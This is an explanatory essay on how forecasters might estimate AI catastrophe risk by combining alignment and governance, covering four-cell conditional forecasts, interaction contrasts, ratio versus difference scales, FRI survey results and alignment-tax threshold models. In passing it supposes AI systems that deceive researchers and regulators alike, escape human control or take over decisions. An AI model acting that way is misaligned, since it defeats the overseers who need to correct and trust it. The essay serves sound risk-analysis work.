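# How forecasters combine alignment and governance when they estimate the risk of AI catastrophe

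## What are forecasters asked when alignment and governance are combined?

An estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe is the probability that advanced artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent collapse or loss of control. Researchers call such an event an existential catastrophe. Most public estimates are a single number. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in 2023 put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has given 10–25% for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, cites both.

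Surveys mostly ask for a single overall probability. The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked researchers how probable it is that future AI will wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) puts the same question, word for word, to language models and also asks for a 90% range around the answer. The range shows how unsure a respondent is, but not what the respondent assumed about the world in which people build the AI, and much of the answer may depend on those assumptions.

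Two of these assumptions concern alignment and governance. Alignment is the technical problem of "ensuring AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests", as *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, defines it. Alignment is *adequate* if researchers have solved this problem well enough for the systems that companies are building. Governance is *adequate* if companies and states are able and willing to slow, check or stop dangerous AI development, and to apply the safety methods they know. For example, if a company knows how to make its system safe but skips the work because a rival is close behind, alignment is adequate but governance is not.

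With two factors, each adequate or inadequate, there are four possible situations, or cells:

- **Both adequate.** Engineers can make the systems safe, and institutions see to it that they do. Whatever danger is left is the *residual risk*.
- **Alignment only.** The methods exist, but nobody can make every developer use them or keep the systems out of the wrong hands. An AI that faithfully does what its user wants is still dangerous if the user wants a pathogen.
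- **Governance only.** Nobody knows how to make the systems safe, but governments can hold development back. This may ask a lot of them. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, halting the race would take coordination among all the relevant companies and governments.
- **Neither.** The methods do not work and nobody can stop the companies from building anyway.

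A four-cell survey would ask each forecaster for the risk of catastrophe in each of these situations. (How well "adequate" holds up as a survey word is a separate problem, since one forecaster may picture a competent regulator and another a world treaty.)

### From four risks to one estimate

Each of the four answers is a conditional probability. The forecaster imagines learning, say, that alignment is adequate and governance is not, and then estimates the risk of catastrophe in that case. An overall estimate also requires the probability of each cell. Multiplying each cell's probability by the risk inside it and adding the four products gives the overall risk, by the law of total probability.

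Two hypothetical forecasters, A and B, both give the cells probabilities of 20, 25, 15 and 40%. The third column below shows the risk A assigns to each cell.

| Cell | Probability of the cell | Risk according to A | A's cell probability × risk | Risk according to B | B's cell probability × risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both adequate | 20% | 2% | 0.40% | 1% | 0.20% |
| Alignment only | 25% | 10% | 2.50% | 27% | 6.75% |
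| Governance only | 15% | 15% | 2.25% | 28% | 4.20% |
| Neither | 40% | 45% | 18.00% | 30% | 12.00% |
| **Overall** | **100%** | | **23.15%** | | **23.15%** |

A and B would both answer 23.15% to the usual question, so a survey would show perfect agreement even though they disagree about every cell. A thinks that either factor alone removes most of the danger, while B thinks that one factor is almost useless without the other and that only the two together make the world safe.

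Forecasters can also agree on how alignment and governance affect the risk but give very different overall estimates. Suppose a third forecaster accepts all four of A's risks but is more optimistic about which cell the world will end up in, and gives the cells probabilities of 50, 25, 15 and 10%. The overall estimate is then 10.25%, less than half of A's. So we can't learn much about how forecasters combine the two factors by comparing their overall estimates. We would need seven numbers from each forecaster instead of one, made up of the four risks and three of the cell probabilities. The fourth probability is whatever is left over from 100%.

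The sum works if the cells cover every possibility and do not overlap. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a similar division, but separates existential outcomes that involve a civilization-scale catastrophe from those that do not, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human power. According to the paper, the multiplication does not require assuming independence, but leaving out the branch without a catastrophe requires explicitly assuming that its probability is zero.

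Asking for the probability of each factor separately and multiplying them assumes that the forecaster treats the factors as independent. In the table, alignment is adequate with probability 45% (20 plus 25) and governance with probability 35% (20 plus 15). Multiplying these gives 15.75% for "both adequate", but A said 20%. A evidently thinks the two tend to go together, perhaps because a government that can slow development also gives researchers more time for the technical work. Calculating all four cells by multiplication would lower A's total from 23.15% to about 22.2%. The error is small here, but it could be large for a forecaster who sees the factors as tightly linked.

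### What hangs on the pattern

The pattern determines how the value of work on one factor depends on the state of the other. Solving alignment lowers A's risk by 35 percentage points (from 45% to 10%) if governance is inadequate, but by 13 points (from 15% to 2%) if governance is already adequate. For B, solving alignment helps more when governance is adequate, lowering risk by 27 points compared with 3 when it is inadequate.

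A and B have the same headline estimate but should reach opposite conclusions about when to fund alignment research. Suppose a research program raises the chance of adequate alignment by ten percentage points. By A's numbers, it cuts the risk by 3.5 points in a badly governed world and 1.3 points in a well governed one. By B's numbers, the cuts are 0.3 and 2.7 points. A should therefore be most willing to fund the research when good governance looks very unlikely. B should expect either alignment research or political work to achieve little while the other problem remains unsolved.

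The gap between two cells equals the effect of moving from one to the other only if nothing else differs between them. A forecaster asked to assume that governance is adequate may picture a world where AI arrived slowly, or where a frightening accident made everyone take the danger seriously, and may lower their risk estimate partly for those reasons. The gap then overstates or understates what better governance would itself achieve.

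### The skeptics and the concerned

Much of the evidence on how forecasters think about alignment and governance comes from a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree try to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

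FRI recruited 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts) and two were domain experts. All 11 had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in a 2022 FRI tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers with knowledge of AI, found largely through the funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community. FRI expected them to answer above 10%. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two groups read background material, argued on an online forum and held one-on-one video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

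The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as extinction or "unrecoverable collapse", which meant either world output below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or a human population below one million. Either condition had to begin before 2100 and last at least a million years without a break. This definition is narrower than the usual one because it excludes a future in which people live comfortably but AI systems make all the decisions. One concerned participant lowered their forecast for that reason, after moving some probability from catastrophe to "takeover".

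Over eight weeks of discussion, the skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The highest final forecast among the skeptics was 2%, still below the concerned group's lowest, 2.4%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to how policymakers were responding to AI that spring, which has more to do with governance than with the skeptics' arguments. The groups differed because the skeptics relied on the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group relied on what has tended to happen to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrives.

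"Belief updating in AI-risk debates" (*Risk Analysis*, 2025), a journal version, covers two such studies. The groups again failed to resolve their disagreement about 2100, but for horizons beyond 2500, both put the risk of extremely bad outcomes from AI at 30–40%.

The medians are poor estimates of what superforecasters or AI experts in general believe, because they come from two small groups that FRI picked for disagreeing with each other. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025, so the record so far does not favor either type of forecaster. The medians are also more than three years old. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both types have since raised their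 expectations of how much AI will matter by 2040, which does not necessarily mean that they now think catastrophe is more likely.

Even without four-cell data, a skeptic's overall risk estimate limits what they can believe about each cell, because no cell can contribute more than the total. A forecaster whose overall risk is 0.12%, and who gives the "neither" cell a 40% chance, can put the risk inside that cell at 0.3% at most. Another forecaster with the same overall risk who shared A's view that the risk there is 45% would have to put the chance of both factors failing below 0.3%. So a typical skeptic is either almost certain that humanity will get at least one of the two right, or thinks that getting both wrong would very probably not end in an existential catastrophe as FRI defined it. The overall estimate is compatible with either view. For a forecaster whose overall risk is 20%, nearly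 any pattern of cell estimates is possible.

### What has been asked so far

The FRI study collected conditional forecasts. Participants considered possible events by 2030 and, supposing each one occurred, answered "what is your probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100?" Each event creates two cases, one where it happens and one where it does not. Rosenberg and colleagues give two illustrations, each using an event with a 20% chance of happening. In the first, a concerned forecaster starts at 25% and would move to 6.2% if the event happened and 29.7% if it did not. In the second, a skeptic starts at 1% and would move to 3.37% if the event happened and 0.41% if it did not. In both, the two conditional forecasts, weighted by 20% and 80%, average to the original forecast, as they must.

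Asking about alignment and governance separately does not produce the four estimates in the four-cell design, however. Going by the table, A would put the risk at about 6.4% with adequate alignment and 36.8% without it, and at about 7.6% with adequate governance and 31.5% without it. These answers show that A thinks both factors help, but not whether A thinks the second still helps once the first is in place, because each figure combines two cells. The Forecasting Research Institute had a similar problem with its own questions. It notes in its summary of the study that the events are presumably correlated, and that it does not know how people would update if several of them happened together.

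No published survey appears to have asked the same forecasters all four questions. The available evidence is partial and consists of forecasts conditional on particular technical or institutional events, forecasts under different speeds of AI progress, surveys with separate questions about different causes of failure, and forecasters' written reasons for their estimates.

The most recent forecasts are conditional on the speed of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. The survey defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, a far lower threshold than a million years of collapse. The scenarios specify what AI can do by 2030 but not whether anyone has aligned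 it or can restrain its builders, so each figure is an average over all four combinations of alignment and governance. *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an older poll of AI risk researchers, is closer in subject because it has two separate questions about what might cause the failure. But those questions cover the probability that a given cause leads to disaster, while a survey of the four combinations would have to collect the risk that remains once that cause is removed.

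## Which answers show that either factor suffices, and which that both are needed?

The either-suffices rule and the both-needed rule give the same answers when both factors are adequate and when neither is. They differ when only one is adequate. The risk is then low under the either-suffices rule, but under the both-needed rule it is as high as if both were inadequate.

| Alignment | Governance | Risk if either factor suffices | Risk if both are needed |
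|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Adequate | Low | Low |
| Adequate | Inadequate | Low | High |
| Inadequate | Adequate | Low | High |
| Inadequate | Inadequate | High | High |

A forecaster might think either factor suffices because they expect an aligned system to refuse to help with a catastrophe, whoever owns it, and a capable government to stop anyone from building a system that nobody can align. Another might think both are needed because they believe an aligned system does whatever its owner wants, including mass murder, and no government can hold back a dangerous technology forever. A survey that covered only the best and worst cells could not distinguish these two forecasters.

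### Allowing for protections that fail

"Low" and "high" are too crude for people who think in probabilities, and few forecasters would treat an adequate factor as a perfect one. A few quantities turn the truth tables into risks:

- *h* is the risk of catastrophe if protection fails.
- *r* is the risk of a catastrophe that neither factor could prevent, however well it worked. This is only part of the residual risk, because two adequate factors can still fail.
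- *f_A* and *f_G* are the chances that alignment and governance fail to protect. Each is 1 if the factor is inadequate, and something smaller, such as 0.1, if it is adequate.

Under the either-suffices rule, protection fails only if both factors fail. If they fail independently of each other, the chance of that is f_A · f_G, so:

risk = r + (1 − r) · h · f_A · f_G

Under the both-needed rule, protection holds only if both factors hold, which has probability (1 − f_A)(1 − f_G). In every other case it fails:

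risk = r + (1 − r) · h · [1 − (1 − f_A)(1 − f_G)]

The (1 − r) keeps the sum from counting the same catastrophe twice.

Suppose r is 1%, h is 60%, and an adequate factor fails one time in ten. If only alignment is adequate, governance is certain to fail. The either-suffices rule then gives a risk of 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 1, or 6.9%. Under the both-needed rule, the failure of governance is enough to keep the bracket at 1, so the risk is 60.4%.

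| Adequate factors | Either suffices | Both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60.4% | 60.4% |
| One | 6.9% | 60.4% |
| Both | 1.6% | 12.3% |

The last row differs even though both truth tables have "low" there. Two adequate factors both fail only 1% of the time, but at least one fails 19% of the time, and under the both-needed rule one failure is enough. So a forecaster who gives a fairly high risk for the best cell may believe that both factors are needed, but this is weak evidence because they may simply have a high r.

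The numbers in the last row also depend on the two factors failing independently. If the same thing always defeats both, such as an AI system that deceives researchers and regulators alike, the factors fail together 10% of the time and both rules give 6.9% for the best cell. The middle row does not change, so the one-factor cells are a better guide to which rule the answers follow.

### The interaction contrast

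A forecaster's four answers can be combined into one number, which is positive if they lean toward either factor sufficing and negative if they lean toward both being needed. It is the risk with neither factor, minus the two risks with one factor, plus the risk with both. VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Attributing Effects to Interactions*, call this the standard interaction contrast on the additive scale. In the example, the either-suffices rule gives 60.4 − 6.9 − 6.9 + 1.6, or about +48 percentage points, and the both-needed rule gives 60.4 − 60.4 − 60.4 + 12.3, or about −48.

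The contrast is the number of points that adequate alignment removes when governance is inadequate, minus the number it removes when governance is adequate. For forecaster A from the previous section that is 35 − 13, or +22, and for B it is 3 − 27, or −24. Swapping alignment and governance in the calculation gives the same result. A positive contrast means that each factor removes more points when the other is inadequate, as with substitutes, and a negative one means that each removes more when the other is adequate.

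The size of the contrast is hard to compare between people who give very different risks. A skeptic who accepts the either-suffices rule, with h at 0.3% and no r, would answer 0.3, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.003%. The contrast is about a quarter of a percentage point, roughly 200 times smaller than in the example above, though the rule is the same. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, describe a measure that solves this problem by dividing the contrast by the total effect of both factors, which here is the risk with neither minus the risk with both. The result is 82% for both the skeptic and the example, 51% for A and −83% for B. As long as neither factor raises the risk, the measure ranges from −100% to +100%.

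A survey could also ask only for the sign of the contrast. In *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks*, Druzdzel and van der Gaag (1995) argue that experts are uncomfortable giving exact numbers but that many can state with conviction which way two factors interact. Their method turns each such statement into an inequality and keeps only the probability distributions that satisfy it. A forecaster who refused to fill in four cells might still say whether solving alignment would remove more percentage points of risk in a well governed world or in a badly governed one. That answer would give the sign of the contrast but would not show how close the forecaster comes to either pure rule.

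### Synergistic hazards are substitute protections

"A catastrophe requires both failures" expresses the either-suffices rule, although it sounds like the both-needed rule. If both protections must fail before a catastrophe happens, either one is enough to prevent it. Likewise, "either failure is enough for catastrophe" means that both protections are needed.

The confusion arises easily because the literature on interaction mostly comes from epidemiology, where the factors are usually hazards. VanderWeele and Knol give the risk of lung cancer for people with and without exposure to tobacco and asbestos. It is 0.11% with neither, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. The contrast is +3 percentage points, and an epidemiologist would say that the two hazards act synergistically. The corresponding protections are not smoking and avoiding asbestos. Not smoking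 lowers the risk by 3.8 points for someone exposed to asbestos and by 0.8 points for someone who is not. Each protection does more good when the other is absent, so they are substitutes.

An imaginary genetic disease in the same tutorial matches the either-suffices truth table exactly. One gene variant stops the body from making one protein, another variant stops it from making a second, and the disease occurs only if both proteins are missing. VanderWeele and Knol use it to show that a statistical interaction need not involve a physical one, since absent proteins cannot physically interact. Similarly, a forecaster can believe that catastrophe requires both alignment and governance to fail without believing that either failure makes the other worse.

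Economists usually apply the word "complements" to things people want. In *Complementarities and Systems* (1994), an essay on Japanese firms, Milgrom and Roberts count activities as complements if doing more of one increases the returns to doing more of another. Mathematicians call this property supermodularity. Here the thing people want is safety, or one minus the risk. With two factors that are each on or off, safety is supermodular if safety with both plus safety with neither is at least as large as the sum of safety with each factor alone. Replacing risk with safety reverses the sign of the contrast, so safety is supermodular when the contrast in risk is negative or zero, as it is under the both-needed rule.

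In computer science, Wellman (1990) uses the same inequality, supermodularity, to define "qualitative synergy" in networks of probabilities (*Exploiting Functional Dependencies in Qualitative Probabilistic Reasoning*). Qualitative synergy describes only whether two variables reinforce or weaken each other's influence on a third. If the third variable is whether a catastrophe happens, the synergy has the same sign as the interaction contrast, provided that both factors are coded as hazards or both as protections.

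The proviso is needed because relabelling just one factor reverses the sign. Druzdzel and van der Gaag give sexual intercourse and condom use as an example of negative synergy in causing HIV infection, because a condom weakens the effect of intercourse. If the second variable were "no condom", the synergy would be positive. A survey question that paired "misaligned AI" with "good governance" would mix a hazard and a protection in the same way, and a careless analyst could mistake negative synergy for positive, or the reverse.

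Milgrom and Roberts also point out that when practices are strong complements, a company that copies only some of them from a successful firm can end up worse off than if it had copied none. Neither truth table includes this possibility. A forecaster would be describing a similar case if they put the risk at 60% with neither factor and 65% with alignment alone, perhaps because companies and armies would hand far more power to AI systems that reliably obey them. If the risk with both factors was low, the contrast would be strongly negative, but "both needed" would understate the problem, since solving alignment first would raise the risk.

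### Differences and ratios can give opposite verdicts

The comparisons so far have been in percentage points, but many people think about risk in proportions ("this would halve it"), which can change the conclusion. With r set to zero, the either-suffices rule gives a risk of 60% with neither factor adequate, 6% with one and 0.6% with both. Each adequate factor divides the risk by ten, whether or not the other is adequate, so the factors don't interact on a ratio scale. They do interact in percentage points, because the first factor removes 54 points and the second only 5.4.

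The table shows what adequate alignment does on each scale for the rules and for the two hypothetical forecasters.

| | Points removed, governance inadequate | Points removed, governance adequate | Risk divided by, governance inadequate | Risk divided by, governance adequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices, r = 0 | 54 | 5.4 | 10 | 10 |
| Either suffices, r = 1% | 53.5 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 4.4 |
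| Both needed, r = 1% | 0 | 48.1 | 1 | 4.9 |
| A | 35 | 13 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| B | 3 | 27 | 1.1 | 28 |

A's answers make the factors look like substitutes in percentage points and complements in ratios, although A's beliefs are the same in both columns. The unpreventable risk r also has a surprisingly large effect on the ratios. Adding one percentage point of it makes two independent protections look like substitutes on the ratio scale too, because neither protection can remove that risk. The same addition barely changes the contrast in percentage points.

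The lung cancer figures follow the same pattern as A's. The contrast is positive, but the risk for people with both exposures is only 0.78 times what it would be if the two relative risks multiplied. VanderWeele and Knol cite the general result that if both factors affect the outcome, a lack of interaction on one of these scales guarantees an interaction on the other. So saying that alignment and governance "interact" in someone's forecast means very little without specifying the scale.

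Psychologists have faced this problem in memory experiments. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagines a study where people recall fewer items after 20 seconds than after 5, and where the drop is larger in one condition than in the other. The larger drop doesn't establish that people forget faster in that condition, because the experiment measures the probability of a correct response, while the theory is about the quality of what people have stored. Loftus draws four possible curves linking quality to probability. For the same data, forgetting is faster in the condition with the larger drop under two of the curves, equally fast in both conditions under another, and slower under the last. Wellman gives a simpler example, in which salary and interest add up to income, but whether they reinforce each other's effect on a person's *tax* depends on whether the tax is progressive.

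Some patterns survive any change of scale that keeps the risks in the same order. Loftus explains that these are the patterns in which the two lines on a graph cross or touch. The both-needed rule produces one, since alignment has no effect if governance is inadequate and a large effect otherwise, and rescaling can't turn zero effect into a nonzero one. The either-suffices rule produces one only if adequate factors never fail, so that a second one adds nothing. If they sometimes fail, a second factor still lowers the risk (from 6.9% to 1.6%), which is a small change in percentage points but a large one as a ratio. A forecaster who gives exactly the same risk for two cells therefore reveals more about the rule than one who gives two low but different risks.

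The difference scale is the right one for deciding where to spend money. VanderWeele and Knol argue this using the example of a drug in short supply. In one group of patients it raises the cure rate from 2% to 5%, and in another from 4% to 10%. The ratio is 2.5 in both, but 100 doses cure three extra people in the first group and six in the second. If the last figure were 9%, the ratio would favor the first group, even though the drug would still cure more people in the second. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman similarly held that researchers should judge interaction by its departure from additivity. *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction as a Departure from Additivity* (Thompson and Zhao, 2020) quotes reporting guidelines from 2007 that describe a consensus for using absolute risks in public health and clinical decisions. The same reasoning applies to a funder of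 AI safety work, who wants to know by how many percentage points a grant lowers the probability of catastrophe.

Ratios are more useful for working out how a forecaster thinks the protections operate. VanderWeele and Knol describe a cancer that develops in two independent stages, each with a 1% chance. One exposure raises the chance of the first stage to 2%, another raises the chance of the second to 5%, and neither affects the other's stage. The overall risk is 0.01% with neither exposure, 0.02% with the first, 0.05% with the second and 0.10% with both. The exposures multiply the risk by 2 and 5 separately and by exactly 10 together, yet the contrast is positive. A positive contrast from an AI forecaster may likewise reflect only the belief that a catastrophe would have to get past two barriers, so it does not show that the forecaster thinks regulators could do the job of alignment researchers.

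The ratio scale also corresponds to a question about hindsight. Suppose the catastrophe has happened and investigators establish that alignment was inadequate. Whether this should make them suspect governance less depends on whether the risks multiply. Druzdzel and Henrion (1993), in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*, study this kind of inference, in which one cause "explains away" another. Assume that each factor independently has an even chance of being adequate, and set r to zero again. Under the either-suffices rule, the catastrophe raises the probability that governance was inadequate to 91%, and the finding about alignment does not change it. Under the both-needed rule, the catastrophe raises it to 63%, and the finding about alignment lowers it to 50%, because one failure already accounts for what happened. A forecaster who finds four conditional risks hard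 to imagine may find this question easier. The inference works only for someone who thinks the factors are independent to begin with, which A does not.

Statisticians often use a third scale, log-odds, which can change the verdict again and on which a threshold model can be built.

### When one factor is necessary and the other only helps

Both pure rules treat alignment and governance symmetrically, but a forecaster need not. One might think that no amount of regulation can make up for not knowing how to control a superhuman system, while good regulation would still be useful once researchers knew how. For this person alignment is necessary and governance only helps. A small change to the both-needed formula captures the view:

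risk = r + (1 − r) · h · [1 − (1 − f_A)(1 − m · f_G)]

The new quantity *m* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much a failure of governance matters when alignment holds. If *m* is 1, the formula is the both-needed rule, and if *m* is 0, governance makes no difference. With *m* at 0.3 and everything else as before, the risk is 60.4% with neither factor, 60.4% with governance alone, 23.0% with alignment alone and 8.5% with both.

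Another forecaster might treat governance as the necessary factor. Without it, a solution to alignment might go unused, whereas a government that could halt development would reduce the risk even if nobody had solved alignment. Swapping the two factors in the formula then gives a risk of 60.4% with alignment alone and 23.0% with governance alone.

These two forecasters would give opposite advice about what to fix first, but both have a contrast of −14.4 points. A third forecaster who gave 41.7% for each of the one-factor cells would have the same contrast, because those two answers enter it only as a sum. The contrast can separate substitutes from complements, but it can't show whether one factor has a much larger effect than the other. Finding that difference requires comparing the two one-factor cells directly.

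### A forecaster who cannot decide between the rules

Suppose that "high" in the truth tables means 60% and "low" means 2%, and that a forecaster gives each pure rule a 50% chance of being true. Both rules give a risk of 60% with neither factor and 2% with both. With only one factor, one rule gives 2% and the other 60%, so the forecaster's estimate is the average, 31%. The four answers are then 60%, 31%, 31% and 2%, and the contrast is zero.

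Each factor appears to remove 29 points regardless of the other, which neither rule would predict. An analyst who took the table at face value would conclude that the forecaster sees alignment and governance as separate, additive contributions to safety. In fact this person is sure that the factors interact strongly and does not know in which direction. On the ratio scale the table is misleading in another way. Alignment divides the risk by about 2 if governance is inadequate and by 15.5 if it is adequate, so the forecaster looks like a firm believer in complements. (The average of a group split evenly between the two rules would look just the same.)

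Splitting confidence less evenly between the two rules produces intermediate tables. Someone who shared A's views of the best and worst cells and was 76% confident in the either-suffices rule would give about 12.5% for each one-factor cell, the average of A's two answers. B's table is close to what someone 91% confident in the both-needed rule would give. A moderate contrast may therefore reflect either a moderate belief about how the factors combine or uncertainty about whether an extreme rule is right.

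Suppose that improving alignment or governance never causes a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. In some possible futures, catastrophe then happens regardless of either factor, and in some it never happens. In others, it depends on alignment alone or on governance alone. All of these futures cancel out of the contrast, so it equals the share of futures where catastrophe requires both factors to be inadequate, minus the share where either inadequate factor is enough. For the undecided forecaster, both shares are 29%, so the contrast is zero.

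But a forecaster for whom both shares are zero could give the same answers. Suppose this forecaster thinks there are two unrelated dangers. In 29% of futures, an AI system escapes human control unless researchers have solved alignment, and governance doesn't help. In another 29%, somebody uses an obedient system to cause a catastrophe unless governments prevent it, and alignment doesn't help. In a further 2%, catastrophe happens even with both. The risks are again 60% with neither factor, 31% with either one alone and 2% with both.

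A positive contrast is more informative. VanderWeele and Knol show that, under the same assumption, it sets a minimum for the share of cases in which the outcome requires both hazards. By A's numbers, then, either adequate alignment or adequate governance would be enough to prevent catastrophe in at least 22% of futures, provided that the cells differ in nothing else. The assumption is strong, and data cannot confirm it. Smoking presumably never protects anyone from lung cancer, but alcohol may prevent strokes in some people and cause them in others, and some forecasters may think that tight government control of AI would likewise prevent catastrophe in some futures and cause it in others. VanderWeele and Knol therefore offer a stricter test that doesn't need the assumption. It omits the final step of adding back the risk with both factors. A's result is still positive, at 45 − 10 − 15 =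 20 points.

A funder who has to choose today can treat the undecided forecaster and the one who sees two separate dangers alike, because both expect 29 points from either factor. They differ on the value of research into how alignment and governance combine. The undecided forecaster has good reason to fund it. If one factor were already adequate, learning that either suffices would make the other nearly worthless, while learning that both are needed would double its value to 58 points. The forecaster who sees two dangers would expect to learn nothing from the research. Asking whether one adequate factor alone would protect against only some kinds of danger, or against either all of them or none, could tell the two forecasters apart.

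## Could one threshold model produce both patterns?

Two forecasters can agree about how alignment and governance combine and still give answers that suggest opposite rules. This can happen if both think safety depends on whether total effort passes some critical level, but disagree about how high that level is.

"Threshold" can mean two things here. In one sense, each factor has its own critical level, like the O-rings that failed on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which either held back hot gas or let it through. A forecaster might think that alignment methods are useless until they really work, and that a treaty is useless until every major power signs it. These thresholds define when each factor is adequate but not what happens when only one of them is, so they are compatible with both the either-suffices rule and the both-needed rule.

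Alternatively, the two efforts might add up, and humanity would avoid catastrophe if their total exceeds the difficulty of the problem. Suppose each adequate factor contributes one unit of effort. If the difficulty is half a unit, either factor is enough. If it is one and a half units, both are needed, and if it is two and a half, catastrophe happens even with both. This combined-effort model can produce either truth table, depending only on the difficulty.

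### What safety costs and who will pay for it

The "alignment tax" expresses the combined-effort model in economic terms. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines the tax as the extra resources an aligned AI system requires compared with an unaligned one, including money, developers' time and computing power, plus any performance lost. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. If alignment destroys all of a system's performance, the only choice is between an unaligned system and none.

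The alignment researcher Paul Christiano used the term "alignment tax" in a 2019 talk for "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment", as Wiktionary's *alignment tax* records, and credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Christiano said that technical work can lower the tax, or companies and governments can become more willing to accept it. The second route is largely a matter of governance, because it includes persuading developers and coordinating groups of them, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment tax*. Success requires the tax to be smaller than the most they are willing to accept.

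Suppose competition leaves companies willing to pay a tax of up to 10%. Adequate alignment research lowers the tax by 30 percentage points, and adequate governance raises the amount companies will pay by 30 points. The table shows the result for two starting taxes.

| Adequate factors | Starting tax of 35% | Starting tax of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Will pay 10, tax is 35: fails | Will pay 10, tax is 50: fails |
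| Alignment only | Will pay 10, tax is 5: succeeds | Will pay 10, tax is 20: fails |
| Governance only | Will pay 40, tax is 35: succeeds | Will pay 40, tax is 50: fails |
| Both | Will pay 40, tax is 5: succeeds | Will pay 40, tax is 20: succeeds |

Research has the same effect in both columns, and so does governance. Either is enough when the gap between the tax and the willingness to pay starts at 25 points, but both are needed when it starts at 40. This gap is the "difficulty" in the combined-effort model. The same thing happens if the effects are proportional. If research divides the tax by three and governance triples the willingness to pay, either one can close a twofold gap, but closing a fivefold gap takes both.

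Research may be unable to remove the whole tax, though. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) derives a scaling law in which part of the tax vanishes as models grow, while another part depends on the structure of the data and can't be reduced. If the irreducible part is more than companies will accept voluntarily, research can't succeed without some governance.

The tax also changes as AI becomes more capable. Owen Cotton-Barratt argues in *Safety tax functions* (2024) that it typically has a peak, and that the height of this peak probably matters most for how hard coordination will be. A tax that never exceeds 0.1% should be fairly easy to pay, while one that reaches a thousand times the spending on capabilities would take "very serious coordination". So a government that can make companies pay the average tax may still fail to do so when the tax peaks.

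The threshold model covers only the danger from misaligned systems. Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* puts coping with the effects of AI in a separate category. In a comment on it, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, divides policy work into improving the ability to pay technical taxes and improving the ability to handle AI's impacts. Governance that keeps people from misusing an obedient system lowers the risk without closing any gap between the tax and the willingness to pay it.

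### From an unknown difficulty to a smooth curve

In the table, each combination either fails or succeeds, but a forecaster doesn't know the difficulty and so gives a probability. Cotton-Barratt modelled this in 2014 for one-off problems, such as building an economical fusion reactor or settling the Goldbach conjecture in number theory. Each problem has a critical threshold D, and spending less than D achieves nothing, while spending D solves the problem. For someone who knows D, the chance of success is a step from zero to one at D, but someone who doesn't know D averages over many possible steps, which gives a smooth curve.

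If every order of magnitude between a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest y is equally likely, the chance of success after spending z is

chance of success = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

With x at 1 and y at 100, spending 10 gives a 50% chance of solving the problem, and each doubling within the range adds about 15 percentage points. Extra spending that stays below the range does nothing. A comment on Thomas Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of COVID vaccines. Going from $1 million to $2 million would not have given an appreciable chance of solving the problem, because neither sum could pay for distributing doses to billions of people, but going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have.

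A logistic curve has a similar shape with rounded corners. Suppose a forecaster's beliefs about D follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with slightly heavier tails than the normal, centered on D₀ and with spread s. Alignment contributes effort *a* and governance contributes *g*. The risk of catastrophe is the probability that D exceeds their total:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)), where L = (D₀ − a − g) / s

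L is the log-odds of catastrophe, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of catastrophe. It is 0 when the risk is 50%, +3 when the risk is about 95%, and −3 when it is about 5%. Each factor, when adequate, lowers L by a fixed amount whether or not the other is adequate, so the two do not interact on this scale.

Yudkowsky described the practical consequences in MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a dialogue about a startup that is building drones to buy and sell goods, run by a man with no interest in security. An investor hopes that good advice could raise the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10%. The security expert replies that effort on such problems multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. If the odds are a million to one against, advice that improves them fivefold only brings them to 200,000 to one, and the chance still rounds to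 0.0%. For a project with a 15% chance, the expert says it could make sense to look for ways to reach 30% or 80%. The same fivefold improvement would raise 15% to 47%.

In 2022 Yudkowsky applied this to humanity as a whole and proposed measuring progress in the log-odds of survival, a scale on which the logistic curve becomes a straight line. Doubling any tiny chance of survival then counts as one bit of progress. People who think the situation is nearly hopeless can use this unit to compare projects that would all look worthless in percentage points.

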